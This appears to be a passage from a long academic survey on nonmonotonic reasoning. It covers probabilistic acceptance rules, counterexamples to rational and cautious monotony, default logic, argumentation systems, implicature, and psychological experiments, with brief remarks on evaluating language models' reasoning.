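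Ernest Adams and Judea Pearl counted a rule as sound if we can make its conclusion as probable as we like by making its premises probable enough. This is a weaker requirement than preserving a fixed threshold. For example, a conjunction of two conclusions is guaranteed a probability of at least 0.99 if each conclusion has a probability of at least 0.995.

The other rules of System P also meet this standard, because each use lowers the conclusion's guaranteed probability by no more than the "and" rule would. A proof has finitely many steps, so sufficiently probable premises will keep its conclusion's probability high. Monotony doesn't meet the standard, because however close P(C|A) is to 1, P(C|A and B) can be zero if B picks out the exceptions. Adams and Pearl showed that System P captures the rules that meet the standard.

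Makinson objects that this restores the "and" rule too completely and brings back the lottery paradox. How probable the premises must be depends on how many the reasoner combines. With a million tickets, a probability of 0.999999 for each premise is still not high enough, and a person who has settled on a threshold gets no warning when she has combined too many premises.

Rational monotony also fails under this standard, since we can build a city like the one above for any threshold below 1. Lehmann and Magidor recover it by defining near certainty with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. A |~ C then means that the exceptions to C have only an infinitesimal probability given A. If the reasoner doesn't conclude not-B from A, then B's probability given A is above some ordinary positive fraction. The exceptions to C can therefore make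 up only an infinitesimal part of the cases where A and B both hold, so she still concludes C after learning B.

In the city, almost all the new restaurants could be closed on Mondays because there were about as many Monday closures as new restaurants. Rational monotony is safe for a reasoner whose exceptions are far rarer than anything else she takes seriously. People who work with ordinary probabilities, such as a 10% chance of rain, usually can't rely on their exceptions being that rare.

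### Lin and Kelly against Leitgeb

Some philosophers have looked for an acceptance rule that, unlike a fixed threshold, keeps the "and" rule for ordinary probabilities. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly add a requirement about new evidence. A reasoner can update her probabilities by conditioning, which means discarding the cases that the evidence rules out and rescaling the rest, and then derive her new beliefs from the result. Or she can revise her old beliefs directly. Lin and Kelly think both methods should always lead to the same beliefs.

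Lin and Kelly proved in 2012 that this is impossible if the direct revision obeys all the AGM postulates and the acceptance rule meets some minimal conditions, which exclude trivial policies such as accepting only what is certain. They responded by giving up AGM, including the postulate that corresponds to rational monotony. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) describes their replacement, which compares odds.

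In the simplest form of the odds rule, a reasoner rejects a case if another case is more than, say, twice as probable. Suppose that on Mill Street, from the previous section, 50% of the restaurants are old and open on Mondays, 30% are new and open, and 20% are new and closed. A reasoner who knows only that a restaurant is on Mill Street rejects "new and closed", because "old and open" is two and a half times as probable. She expects the restaurant to open on Mondays and has no view on whether it is old. If she learns that it is new, the odds between the remaining cases are 30 to 20. Neither is more than twice as probable as the other, so she no longer expects the restaurant to open on Mondays.

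This is the same failure of rational monotony as before, but the woman on Mill Street now has a better defence. She has compared every pair of cases and finds a ratio of 30 to 20 too small to justify a conclusion. Her comparisons form a preferential model, so she obeys all of System P. Conditioning doesn't change the ratio between any two remaining cases, so her direct revisions always agree with her updated probabilities.

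Hannes Leitgeb's 2013 stability theory of belief keeps rational monotony. He calls a proposition stable if its probability stays above a threshold, such as one half, no matter what the reasoner learns, as long as it is consistent with the proposition. The reasoner believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. At a threshold of one half, a proposition is stable if each case where it is true is more probable than all the cases where it is false combined.

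Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, give an example with four cases, which we can think of as a doctor's possible diagnoses. Flu has probability 0.6, a cold 0.3, and two rarer illnesses 0.05 each. Flu is stable because 0.6 exceeds the remaining 0.4, so the doctor believes that the patient has flu. If a test rules out flu, she believes that the patient has a cold, because 0.3 exceeds the rarer illnesses' combined 0.1.

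Flaminio and colleagues also explain when a plain threshold avoids the lottery problem. If the beliefs it produces are closed under logic, they are the consequences of a single stable proposition. With a threshold of 0.9, the doctor accepts "flu or a cold" and what follows from it, and no conflict arises. With a threshold of 0.65, she accepts "not a cold" (0.7) and "flu or a cold" (0.9), but not "flu" (0.6), even though the first two together imply it.

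Mierzewski proves that stability guarantees rational monotony at any threshold. For a threshold of one half, suppose that S is the strongest stable proposition given A, that C is true throughout S, and that the reasoner doesn't conclude not-B. Then B is true in part of S. Each case in that part is more probable than all the A-cases outside S combined, and so more probable than the ones where B is true. That part of S is therefore stable given "A and B". The reasoner's strongest belief after learning B lies within it, and C is true there, so she still concludes C.

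Requiring stability means giving up the "or" rule. In Mierzewski's example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 4 red, 3 green and 3 blue balls. If the reasoner learns that the ball is red or blue, red is stable, at 4 to 3, and she concludes that it isn't blue. If she learns that it is green, she also concludes that it isn't blue. But she doesn't conclude this before learning either, because red alone is outnumbered 6 to 4, and "red or green" isn't stable because the green balls don't outnumber the blue ones. So she can know that she will believe "not blue" whichever she learns, yet not believe it now. Even plain threshold acceptance doesn't allow that. Mierzewski also shows that the rule fails for more than a few unusual distributions.

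She can also break cut by drawing a new conclusion when she is told something she already believes. If one blue ball is removed, the urn holds 4 red, 3 green and 2 blue. "Red or green" is then stable, because red and green each outnumber blue, while red alone is still outnumbered by the other five balls. So she believes that the ball isn't blue, but not that it is red. If someone then tells her that it isn't blue, she concludes that it is red, because red outnumbers green 4 to 3.

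The table compares the three policies when the reasoner updates her probabilities by conditioning.

| Rule | Fixed threshold | Odds rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | no | yes | yes |
| Or | only if A and B exclude each other | yes | no |
| Cautious monotony | no | yes | yes |
| Cut | no | yes | no |
| Rational monotony | no | no | yes |
| Negation rationality | yes | yes | yes |

In Lin and Kelly's theorem, therefore, updating by conditioning conflicts with rational monotony and the other AGM conditions together, not with rational monotony alone. A reasoner can resolve the conflict by giving up rational monotony or by giving up both "or" and cut. Losing cut seems worse for a system that writes out its reasoning, because its answer could then depend on which steps it wrote down.

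Leitgeb's later work offers another solution, which requires a reasoner's strongest belief to be stable but not to be the strongest stable proposition available. She can then obey all the AGM postulates and keep her beliefs stable after every update. But the probability threshold for belief may have to change when she revises her beliefs. Mierzewski doubts that changing the threshold is rational unless one has independent reasons to accept AGM.

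Stability also depends on how finely the reasoner divides the possibilities. In a fair lottery, no ticket is more likely to win than another, so if she treats each ticket's win as a separate possibility, she has no belief about whether ticket 7 will lose. If she distinguishes only "ticket 7 wins" from "ticket 7 loses", she believes it will lose.

Mierzewski's earlier work on maximum entropy suggests that rational monotony is a reasonable demand on a reasoner who has kept only a ranking of cases, but not on one who still has the probabilities behind it. A reasoner who has lost the probabilities can take the most even distribution that fits her ranking under the stability rule, condition it on the new information, and apply the stability rule again. If she does, her revisions always satisfy AGM, and therefore rational monotony.

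### Is this defence open to language models?

A language model that drops a conclusion after learning something it expected might still be reasoning coherently. It may accept only conclusions whose probability is above some threshold, and the new information may have lowered this one from 0.90 to 0.89, just below that threshold. This defence works only if the model's answers are based on coherent probabilities.

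Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether the probabilities that models state are coherent. They had GPT-4o write claims of uncertain truth and kept 517 after filtering. Each claim came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one, which the researchers checked by hand. They asked seven models for the probability of each statement separately, usually averaging five answers. They tested six of the models on 400 claims and their variants, and GPT-4o on 100.

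The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. With direct questions, the sum was off by more than 10 percentage points in 72% of pairs on average, and in 59% for GPT-4o. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference (73% on average). The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original in only 58% of cases, and the more general claim a higher probability in 72%.

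The figures for specific and general claims probably overstate the incoherence. Freedman and Toni counted equal answers as errors, reasoning that the two versions always differ in probability, but rounding both to 70% isn't a serious contradiction. The negation results don't have this problem. All seven models are old and most are small, but the much newer Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar fault in Li and colleagues' test, described earlier.

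Threshold acceptance also implies that only the probability of B given A decides whether a reasoner concludes B. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) examines the related question of how models judge sentences of the form "if A, then B". Its 144 sentences come from an earlier psychological study and are set in 12 everyday scenes. In one scene, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The two halves are related in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned" but unrelated in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned". In other sentences, the first half counts against the second.

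Two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models rated, from 0 to 100, how probable B is supposing A, and how probable and how acceptable the sentence "If A, then B" is. In every model, ratings of the sentence rose with the probability of B given A. In the baseline condition, they rose about 6.5 points in the larger Llama model and 2 points in the larger Qwen model for every 10-point rise in that probability. After allowing for probability, the larger Qwen model still rated sentences about 30 points higher when A supported B than when A was irrelevant. The larger Llama model came closest to using probability alone, but it also responded to relevance once the prompt included worked examples. People's ratings also depend on both factors, and more systematically than the models' ratings do.

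This evidence counts only indirectly against the threshold defence. A model may rate "if Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" as odd and still infer that the TV works when given the premise that Mark is wearing socks. But the study does show that an evaluator can't use a model's rating of a conditional as a measure of the inference. It is also unclear which numbers would count as the model's probabilities. Orth and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the wording of the statements, and these figures correlated only weakly with the probabilities the model gave in its answers (correlations between 0.07 and 0.19).

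Even for a model with coherent probabilities, the threshold defence covers only near misses of cautious monotony. If the model gives both B and C a probability of 0.9 given A, its probability for C can't consistently fall below 0.889 when it learns B, so a fall to 0.6 would be a mistake whatever the threshold. For rational monotony, an evaluator can't tell whether a fall is a mistake without also knowing the probability the model gave B, since a coherent reasoner's probability falls from 90% to 1% in the city of 1,000 restaurants.

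## Are there good reasons to break them?

Critics also give reasons for breaking the rules other than a probability threshold. Some describe people who seem to reason well and still break a rule. Others point to established systems of defeasible reasoning that break cautious monotony, or to conversations in which a sensible listener would break it.

### Three composers

Robert Stalnaker (1994) gave the best-known counterexample to rational monotony, which Strasser and Antonelli (2024) describe in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. A reasoner believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She then learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. She can't tell which of the two she was wrong about, so she stops believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet is French. She still believes that Satie is French, because nothing she has learned conflicts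 with it. But if she also learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, then all three composers share a nationality. She no longer knows which, so she stops believing that Satie is French.

Let A be "Verdi and Bizet are compatriots", B "Verdi and Satie are compatriots" and C "Satie is French".

| Part of the rule | In this case | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: A \|~ C | Told A, she concludes that Satie is French | Yes |
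| Condition: not A \|~ not-B | Told A, she doesn't conclude that Verdi and Satie have different nationalities, because Verdi may be French | Yes |
| Conclusion: A and B \|~ C | Told that all three are compatriots, she concludes that Satie is French | No |

She would have rejected B before hearing any news, but the rule depends only on whether she rejects B after being told A.

This example has the same structure as the one about the restaurants on Mill Street. Suppose each composer is either French or Italian, and she compares possibilities by which of her original beliefs they overturn. If Verdi and Bizet are Italian and Satie is French, she was wrong only about Bizet. If all three are Italian, she was wrong about Bizet and Satie, which is worse. If all three are French, she was wrong about Verdi, and she can't compare that with either of the other possibilities because it overturns a different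 belief. These comparisons form a preferential model, so she obeys System P while breaking rational monotony.

Stalnaker's counterexample to rational monotony can't be dismissed as a point about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if things were different. Kraus and colleagues attribute an earlier disagreement with Matthew Ginsberg over rational monotony to his reading of conditionals as counterfactuals. Stalnaker's pair of compatriots does come from the debate about counterfactuals, which Shaffer (2016) revisits in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* But the reasoner in Stalnaker's example is deciding what to believe about the actual world after learning something.

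A better reply is that the same reasoning would also make her give up her belief about Satie if she learned the opposite of B. Suppose she hears that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots but that Verdi and Satie are not. Satie is then French if Verdi is Italian, and Italian if Verdi is French, and she has no view about Verdi. She therefore loses the belief whether she learns B or its opposite, which violates negation rationality, the weaker condition that even threshold reasoners obey. She could avoid this by saying that it is worse to be wrong about two composers than about one, but then she should also conclude, on hearing that all three are compatriots, that they are all French.

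Kraus and colleagues found the same fault in circumscription. In their example, a reasoner assumes that an object is not special and has no view on whether it is beautiful. Circumscription makes her drop the assumption if she learns that the object is beautiful if and only if it is special, and also if she learns that it is one or the other but not both. They think an intuitive reasoner would keep the assumption and use it to work out whether the object is beautiful. Similarly, Stalnaker's reasoner could keep her belief that Satie is French and infer that Verdi is French if the two are compatriots, and Italian if they aren't.

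Probabilities support this reply if her evidence is even. Suppose she was 90% sure of each nationality, independently of the others. The chance that all three are French was 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the chance that all three are Italian was 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. After learning that all three are compatriots, she should still be 90% sure that Satie is French. The counterexample works better if her evidence is uneven, for instance if she read about Bizet and Satie in the same unreliable book. After learning A, she might give 50% to "only Satie is French", 30% to "all French" and 20% to "all Italian". Those are the Mill Street percentages from the previous section, and Lin and Kelly's odds rule would let her drop the belief that Satie is French on learning B.

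### Sceptical inference in default logic

Makinson's counterexample to cautious monotony comes from default logic. A reasoner starts with some facts and a list of default rules. In the simplest version, she may apply a rule if she accepts its premise and its conclusion is consistent with everything else she accepts. She continues until no rule adds anything, and logicians call the resulting set of beliefs an extension. If rules conflict, she may reach different extensions by applying them in different orders. Sceptical inference means accepting only what is in every extension.

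The example has two default rules:

- Conclude p.
- From "p or q", conclude not-p.

Let p be "the key is in the drawer" and q be "the key is in the coat". With no facts, the reasoner can apply only the rule for p, because the other rule requires "p or q", which she doesn't yet accept. Once she accepts p, "p or q" follows logically, but she still can't apply the other rule because not-p contradicts what she now believes. The only extension contains both p and "p or q".

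Now suppose she receives "p or q", which she had already concluded, as a fact. She can still conclude p first and reach the same extension as before. But she can also start with the other rule, conclude not-p and infer q, after which she can't apply the rule for p. One extension contains p and the other contains not-p, so by sceptical inference she accepts neither and loses her earlier conclusion p.

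Few people would adopt the rule for not-p, but more ordinary rules can have the same effect. In lecture slides, Nebel, Helmert and Wölfl (2008) prove the failure with three abstract rules, which we can read as rules about hospital staff. People who work on a certain ward are normally doctors, doctors normally own cars, and car owners normally aren't doctors. All three could easily be true. A reasoner who is told that Ana works on the ward concludes that Ana is a doctor and therefore that Ana owns a car. If the reasoner is also told that Ana owns a car, the reasoner can apply the rule about car owners first and conclude that Ana isn't a doctor. Sceptical inference then gives the reasoner no view on whether Ana is a doctor.

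In both examples, the reasoner originally accepted the added fact only because of a conclusion she later gives up. She thought Ana owned a car because she thought Ana was a doctor, so the car was no reason to doubt that Ana was a doctor. Once the car is on her list of facts, nothing shows that she inferred it from Ana's being a doctor, and she can use it to argue that Ana isn't one.

Gerhard Brewka treated this as a defect. His paper *Cumulative default logic*, published in the early 1990s, modifies default logic so that a reasoner stores each conclusion with the assumptions behind it. If she adds "p or q" to her premises, she also records that it depends on p. She may not apply a rule whose conclusion contradicts a recorded assumption, so she can't conclude not-p, and she keeps p.

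This protects a reasoner who writes down her own conclusions, but not one who gets independent evidence for them. If a witness establishes that the key is in the drawer or the coat, "p or q" no longer depends on p, and the reasoner loses p as before. Cautious monotony covers both situations. A language model is in the first when it repeats a step from its own reasoning, and in the second when it finds the same fact in a document.

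The missing record is only part of the problem, because even if we saw Ana's car for ourselves, we would have no good reason to stop thinking she was a doctor. The rule about car owners describes people in general, and we already know that Ana works on a ward where most people are doctors. Basic default logic gives the general rule the same priority as the one about the ward. Makinson's result is therefore better evidence against using default logic as a standard than against cautious monotony. An evaluator who computed an answer key by sceptical inference from these rules would mark a model wrong for still answering that Ana is a doctor.

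Sceptical inference also makes a conflict look like a lack of information. *Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics* (Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro, 2020) objects that logics which accept neither of two conflicting conclusions leave a gap that people may not notice. Its example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. In the paper's own system, the rules about Quakers and Republicans produce an explicit contradiction about the normal Republican Quaker, which an engineer has to resolve by adding a rule.

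### Arguments with weak steps

Some researchers in structured argumentation think a reasonable system may break cautious monotony. In structured argumentation systems, a reasoner builds arguments by chaining strict rules, which have no exceptions, with defeasible ones. Arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other, and a ranking of the rules often determines which attacks succeed. The reasoner accepts the conclusions of the arguments that survive. Henry Prakken and Gerard Vreeswijk concluded from examples of such systems that "cumulativity cannot be required as a minimum requirement for justified belief" (quoted in Stankevicius and Capobianco, *On cumulativity in the context of defeasible argumentation*). Cumulativity here mainly means obeying cut and cautious monotony.

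In 2014 Phan Minh Dung, in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Structured Argumentation for Prioritized Default Reasoning*, gave an example about a university dean. All deans are administrators. There are also three defeasible rules, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- Professors normally teach.
- Administrators normally don't teach.
- Deans are normally professors.

Each argument is as strong as its weakest rule. A reasoner who knows only that someone is a dean can argue that he is a professor and therefore teaches. This argument uses the weakest rule, that deans are professors, so it loses to the argument that he is an administrator and therefore doesn't teach. She concludes that he is a professor who doesn't teach. Then she learns that he is indeed a professor. The argument that he teaches now starts from a fact and uses only the strongest rule, that professors teach, so it wins. She has lost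 "he doesn't teach", which violates cautious monotony, and gained "he teaches", which violates cut.

The case for allowing this is that an inferred premise is weaker than an observed one. Bart Verheij's *Arguments and Defeat* (1995) treats an argument as more cogent if it contains fewer weak steps. When the reasoner confirms that the dean is a professor, she removes a weak step from every argument that relied on inferring this, so a different argument can win.

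Whether she should change her mind depends on how sure she was. If she was 90% sure that the dean was a professor and 90% sure that he didn't teach, learning that he is a professor should barely lower her confidence that he doesn't teach, as with the restaurants that take cards. But such a system can accept an argument with much less support. Suppose that 60 of 100 deans are professors, that 40 of those 60 teach, and that none of the other deans do. Someone who accepts whatever is more likely than not expects a dean to be a professor and also expects him not to teach, because each is 60% likely. If she then learns that he is a professor, the probability that he teaches rises from 40% to 67%, and she is right to change her mind.

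Dung regards the dean example as a fault in the system that produces it, a version of the widely used framework ASPIC+. He argues that if a set of beliefs is meant to be an accurate picture of the world, confirming some of them should make us trust the whole set more, not undermine the others. This is convincing if the reasoner has good grounds for the set as a whole. But only 20 of the 100 deans are professors who don't teach, so when the reasoner concluded that a dean was a professor and that the dean didn't teach, the two conclusions were probably not both true.

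Dung proposes an axiom to rule out such cases. It requires that if we confirm part of an acceptable set of beliefs (an extension), the whole set remains acceptable. But the axiom still allows new extensions to appear. In Makinson's example, the extension containing p remains acceptable when we add "p or q", and sceptical inference loses p only because a second extension, which lacks p, appears.

Li, Oren and Parsons (2017), in *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning*, show that the violations in ASPIC+ arise only when a reasoner decides which arguments to accept. New facts never prevent her from building an argument she could build before, so the construction of arguments obeys even full monotony. They also think that ASPIC+ succeeds in modelling other systems because its logic is weak. A framework that can imitate default logic must also be able to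 imitate its failures. That is a good reason not to build cautious monotony into a modelling tool, but it doesn't tell us whether the reasoners we model reason well.

Some violations are harder to excuse. Stankevicius and Capobianco give an example in Defeasible Logic Programming, another argumentation system, that we can illustrate with an office building. All chemists are scientists, but people who work in the building are normally chemists and normally not scientists. Given that Lee works there, the system accepts both that Lee is a chemist and that Lee is not a scientist. Adding these conclusions to the facts makes the facts contradict each other.

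Argumentation researchers have conditions of their own, and Martin Caminada's do not include cautious monotony. He asks whether a system's conclusions are consistent, include everything that follows from them by strict rules, and are unaffected by unrelated information. In *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018), Borg and Straßer study how well conclusions withstand irrelevant additions, and they also treat cautious monotony as desirable. So the field as a whole does not reject the rule.

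### Remarks that convey more than they state

We often learn more from a remark than the sentence states. The philosopher Paul Grice called this conversational implicature and explained it by listeners' assumption that speakers try to be informative and relevant. In a well-known example, a ship's captain writes in the log that the mate was sober today. A reader who knew only that the man was the ship's mate would have expected him to be sober that day and on most days. The entry confirms that he was sober that day but makes her doubt that he usually is. She has rightly dropped one conclusion after learning something she expected.

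Stalnaker distinguishes two ideas of a defeasible conclusion. It may be part of what a sentence implicitly conveys, or something we should believe after revising our beliefs to accept the sentence. On the first idea, we have little reason to expect cautious monotony, since adding words can change the message of the whole. Muravitsky (2022), in *Two Modes of Nonmonotonic Consequence*, replies that an example of Stalnaker's based on implicature belongs to the study of argumentation, not to logic. In his view, logic deals only with the form of sentences, and the example depends on their content.

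A more useful reply is to state everything that the reader learned. She expected the mate to be sober, but she also learned that the captain thought this worth recording, which she hadn't expected. Cautious monotony requires her to keep her conclusions only when she expected everything she learned, so she hasn't broken it. Kraus and colleagues defended the "or" rule in the same way, by adding to the premises the fact that somebody knows the parrot's sex.

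Makinson's odd rule about the key also makes more sense in a conversation. If we ask where the key is and someone answers "in the drawer or in the coat", we infer that she doesn't know which, since otherwise she would have told us. If we had assumed that the key was in the drawer, we might reasonably become less sure.

This matters for language models because users normally give them facts by stating them. Suppose a user describes Sam's experience and asks a model whether Sam would make a good babysitter. The model says yes, and if asked, it also says that Sam has probably never been convicted of theft. In a second conversation, the user gives the same description but adds that Sam has never been convicted of theft, and the model becomes wary. People seldom mention this unless somebody has raised the question, so the model may be responding as a sensible person would. An evaluator who counts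 this as a violation may be penalising the model for understanding the prompt. But if she accepts this explanation for every conclusion the model drops, no answer will ever count as a violation.

She can reduce the problem by giving the user an ordinary reason to mention the fact. For example, Sam's record could appear on a form that every applicant fills in, or the user could mention it when answering a question from the model. If the model still loses confidence in Sam, implicature is a much weaker justification.

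### Which objections reach the rules themselves

Stalnaker's counterexample is an objection to rational monotony itself, because it satisfies the rule's conditions and doesn't depend on who delivers the news or how. It shows that a reasoner may have grounds for leaving some cases uncompared, although dropping the belief about Satie looks right only if the story includes uneven evidence. The example doesn't count against negation rationality, because it gives her no good reason to drop that belief on both possible answers.

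Only the objection from weak steps counts against cautious monotony itself, and it applies only when the reasoner accepts conclusions on fairly weak evidence. It doesn't justify breaking cautious monotony if she had strong grounds for accepting B and C together. The default-logic example is a reason to repair default logic, and implicature is a reason to present a test's facts carefully.

Cut is more vulnerable to the objection from weak steps. Each uncertain step can lower the conclusion's probability, so a cautious reasoner may want to confirm the intermediate step before accepting the conclusion. An evaluator can't remove this excuse by asking about B and C together, because the reasoner hasn't yet accepted C. Implicature also affects tests of cut, because a remark can suggest a new conclusion as well as cast doubt on an old one.

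## Do people's everyday inferences obey them?

In some experiments, people's answers fit most of the rules of System P, but in others they conflict with one of those rules, cautious monotony. Support for rational monotony is weaker. The results depend on whether the questions are about people, such as lawyers and smokers, or shapes, such as green circles, and on whether researchers analyze individual answers or averages.

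### Ratings of what is possible

In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested the rules by having people rate possibilities instead of judging arguments. They gave 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse 46 questions about imaginary strangers. For example, students marked a line from "not possible at all" to "entirely possible" to rate how possible it was that Simon A. was a vegetarian who enjoyed bullfights, and did the same for a vegetarian who didn't. If a student rated the second combination higher, the researchers counted her as accepting "vegetarian |~ doesn't enjoy bullfights".

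The method comes from possibility theory, which grades cases by how possible they are. Someone who bases all her ratings on one such scale obeys cautious monotony, cut and rational monotony, much as someone who ranks cases by normality does. The researchers shuffled the questions so the students couldn't tell which ones supplied premises and which conclusions.

For each rule, the researchers measured how strongly accepting all the premises was associated with accepting the conclusion. They used the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. Phi was highest for "and" (0.55), lowest for right weakening (0.22), and statistically significant for all six rules they could score.

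The premises for cautious monotony were that lawyers don't dye their hair red and that lawyers have large incomes. Of the 63 students who accepted both, 59 also accepted that lawyers with large incomes don't dye their hair red, so only about 6% broke the rule. But 18 of the other 25 students accepted that conclusion too. The correlation (phi) between accepting both premises and accepting the conclusion was only 0.29, and many students may have believed the conclusion independently of the premises. For rational monotony, about a fifth of the students who met the conditions rejected the conclusion, which was that lawyers who speak Italian have large incomes.

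The researchers treated left logical equivalence as untested because only eight students met the rule's conditions and none of them accepted its conclusion. A student counted as treating "vegetarian" and "doesn't eat meat" as equivalent only if she rated it completely impossible for one to be true of someone without the other.

The published version, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* (2002), tests cut with two topics, and the students' answers fitted the rule for only one of them. Anyone who obeys monotony on a topic automatically obeys cautious monotony there, so the researchers also tested monotony to find the informative cases, where it fails. In those cases the answers still fitted cut, cautious monotony and "and", but the researchers call rational monotony only "plausibly supported". Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007), in *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*,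 list rational monotony among the rules that the experiment did not corroborate.

Baker (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, objects that Da Silva Neves and his colleagues defined their measure of association too vaguely for anyone to repeat the work. Baker ran online surveys on the AGM postulates, again asking people to rate premises and conclusions separately, and found that their answers tended to be consistent with the postulates. This indirectly supports rational monotony, which corresponds to one of the postulates. But Baker judged agreement with a rule by whether people's average rating was high enough, which doesn't show how many individuals obeyed it.

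In *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, Benferhat, Bonnefon and da Silva Neves (2005) tested 13 patterns of inference. This time participants saw the rules as arguments about newly discovered life forms in the Arctic Ocean, so they had little prior knowledge to rely on. The researchers conclude that the results confirm the relevance of System P. Pfeifer and Kleiter summarise the same experiment less favourably. They report that the answers fitted cut and four other rules but were inconclusive about cautious monotony and rational monotony. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the answers had supported cautious monotony and left cut in doubt.

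### Asking for percentages

People disagree about what frequency "normally" or "usually" means, so Pfeifer and Kleiter gave their participants numbers. In their first experiment, 19 students in Salzburg answered 14 questions about guests at proms. For example, they were told that 89% of the guests wear glasses and 91% wear black suits, and were asked what percentage of the guests with glasses wear black suits. They could give one figure or a range. By the calculation used for the restaurants that take cards, a coherent answer lies between about 90% and 100%.

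On average, 52% of the answers were coherent, allowing for small errors. Almost all the others were too low. Someone who answers too low loses more confidence in a conclusion than the new information can justify, as in a serious violation of cautious monotony.

Some questions were much harder than others. If 64% of the guests wear glasses and 98% wear black suits, at least 96.9% of the guests with glasses must wear black suits, because only 2% of all the guests don't. Thirteen of the 19 students gave answers entirely below this, and the average answer ran from 68% to 75%. All 19 answered correctly when both figures were 100%. All 19 were also coherent when both figures were 51%, but almost any answer to that question is coherent.

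Another 20 students answered the same questions without learning how many guests wore glasses. Without that number, nothing follows about how many guests with glasses wear suits. These students gave much wider ranges, averaging 60 percentage points on the first question, compared with 14 in the other group. This suggests that most people don't reason by monotony, although only 27% of the answers covered nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

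Results for contraposition were similar. If 93% of red cars are in a certain car park, the proportion of cars elsewhere that are not red could be anything from 0% to 100%. Between 35% and 60% of participants, depending on the group and the wording, gave nearly this whole range.

Participants did accept chaining, however. They learned that 89% of the cars in a car park were blue and that 91% of blue cars had grey tyre caps. Most gave a fairly narrow range for the proportion of cars in the car park with grey caps, although the two percentages don't constrain that proportion. Pfeifer and Kleiter suggest that participants took "blue cars" to mean the blue cars in that car park, which would make the inference an instance of cut. But people made the same mistake in a later version about skiers in a cable car, where the second percentage explicitly covered the whole ski resort.

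For cut, Pfeifer and Kleiter report that 55% of answers were coherent in one experiment and 66% in another. These figures are unreliable because the upper limits in their results don't match their formula. In one question, 99% of the skiers in a cable car wear blue suits, and 63% of those are instructors. The proportion of instructors in the cable car must be between 62.4% and 63.4%, but the results list the upper limit as 99.4%. The lower limits are correct. Cut fails only when a conclusion is less probable than its premises allow, so these are the limits that matter. The lower end of people's answers was below the correct limit in about 11% of cases in the first experiment and 29% in the second.

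Pfeifer and Kleiter tested how people transfer confidence from premises to a conclusion. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether people withdraw conclusions when they learn more.

### Figures from an imaginary factory

The least favourable results come from *Can Formal Non-monotonic Systems Properly Describe Human Reasoning?* (Kuhnmünch and Ragni, 2014), which tested whether people follow the rules when they have no knowledge of the subject to help them. In the study, 26 students imagined visiting a factory where, for example, green figures are normally checkered and circular figures are normally green. For each of 24 rules, the students either built a conclusion from a printed set of words or answered that nothing followed with certainty.

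About 58% of the answers agreed with the formal systems, and no student agreed with any one system on more than 18 of the 24 rules. Agreement was especially low for cautious monotony, where the reported significance level implies that only 5 of 24 students drew the required conclusion. Only 27% drew the loop inference, which we used earlier to infer from Ann coming to the party that Cara would come, while 46% used chaining.

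The task probably made people look worse than they are. Students had to say whether a conclusion "applies with certainty", but defeasible conclusions aren't certain. People may also fail to think of a conclusion that they would accept if they saw it.

People may also misread the premises in the test of rational monotony. One of the rule's conditions depends on the difference between "not normally green" and "normally not green", and 20 of the 26 students treated the two as equivalent.

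The table compares the possibility ratings from Toulouse (phi), the arguments about Arctic life forms, the percentages from Salzburg (coherent answers) and the factory figures (students who drew the conclusion).

| Rule | Ratings | Arctic life | Percentages | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left logical equivalence | untested | supported | nearly all | no clear majority |
| Right weakening | 0.22 | supported | 87% or more | no clear majority |
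| And | 0.55 | supported | over half | 73% |
| Or | 0.49 | supported | good agreement | 71% |
| Cut | 0.32 | supported | 55% and 66%, as reported | no clear majority |
| Cautious monotony | 0.29 | inconclusive | 52% | about 21% |
| Rational monotony | 0.36 | inconclusive | untested | no clear majority |

### Objects that are already exceptions

Other psychologists have studied how people apply default rules to exceptional cases. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave 80 students problems from a list that AI researchers had compiled to test new logics. The students gave the answer the researchers had agreed on 58.5% of the time.

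People gave the agreed answer less often on one problem. In it, heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. Blocks A and B are heavy, but A isn't on the table and B isn't red. The agreed answer is that B is on the table, because its colour has nothing to do with its location. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find an object unusual in one way expect it to be unusual in others.

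This reluctance doesn't break any of the eight rules. It doesn't break even rational monotony, because learning that B isn't red contradicts an expectation. Like the refusal to conclude that a short Swede is blond, it agrees with rational closure but not with lexicographic closure.

A later experiment is a bigger problem for rational monotony. In Elio and Pelletier (1996), *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, participants read, for example, that medical journals are usually in the health sciences library but that *Cardiac News* is kept in a reading room. They then had to say where another journal, *Drug Developments*, was. Across four such stories, people applied the default rule in 70% of their answers. Another group also read that the two objects in each story shared features that might explain the exception, such as being expensive and often stolen. This group applied the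 default rule in only 45%.

Rational monotony requires people to keep their conclusion unless they already expected the journals not to be expensive or at risk of theft. But dropping the conclusion seems sensible, since whatever made the librarians move one journal may have made them move the other. The extra facts make the exception more likely, though not likely enough to be expected.

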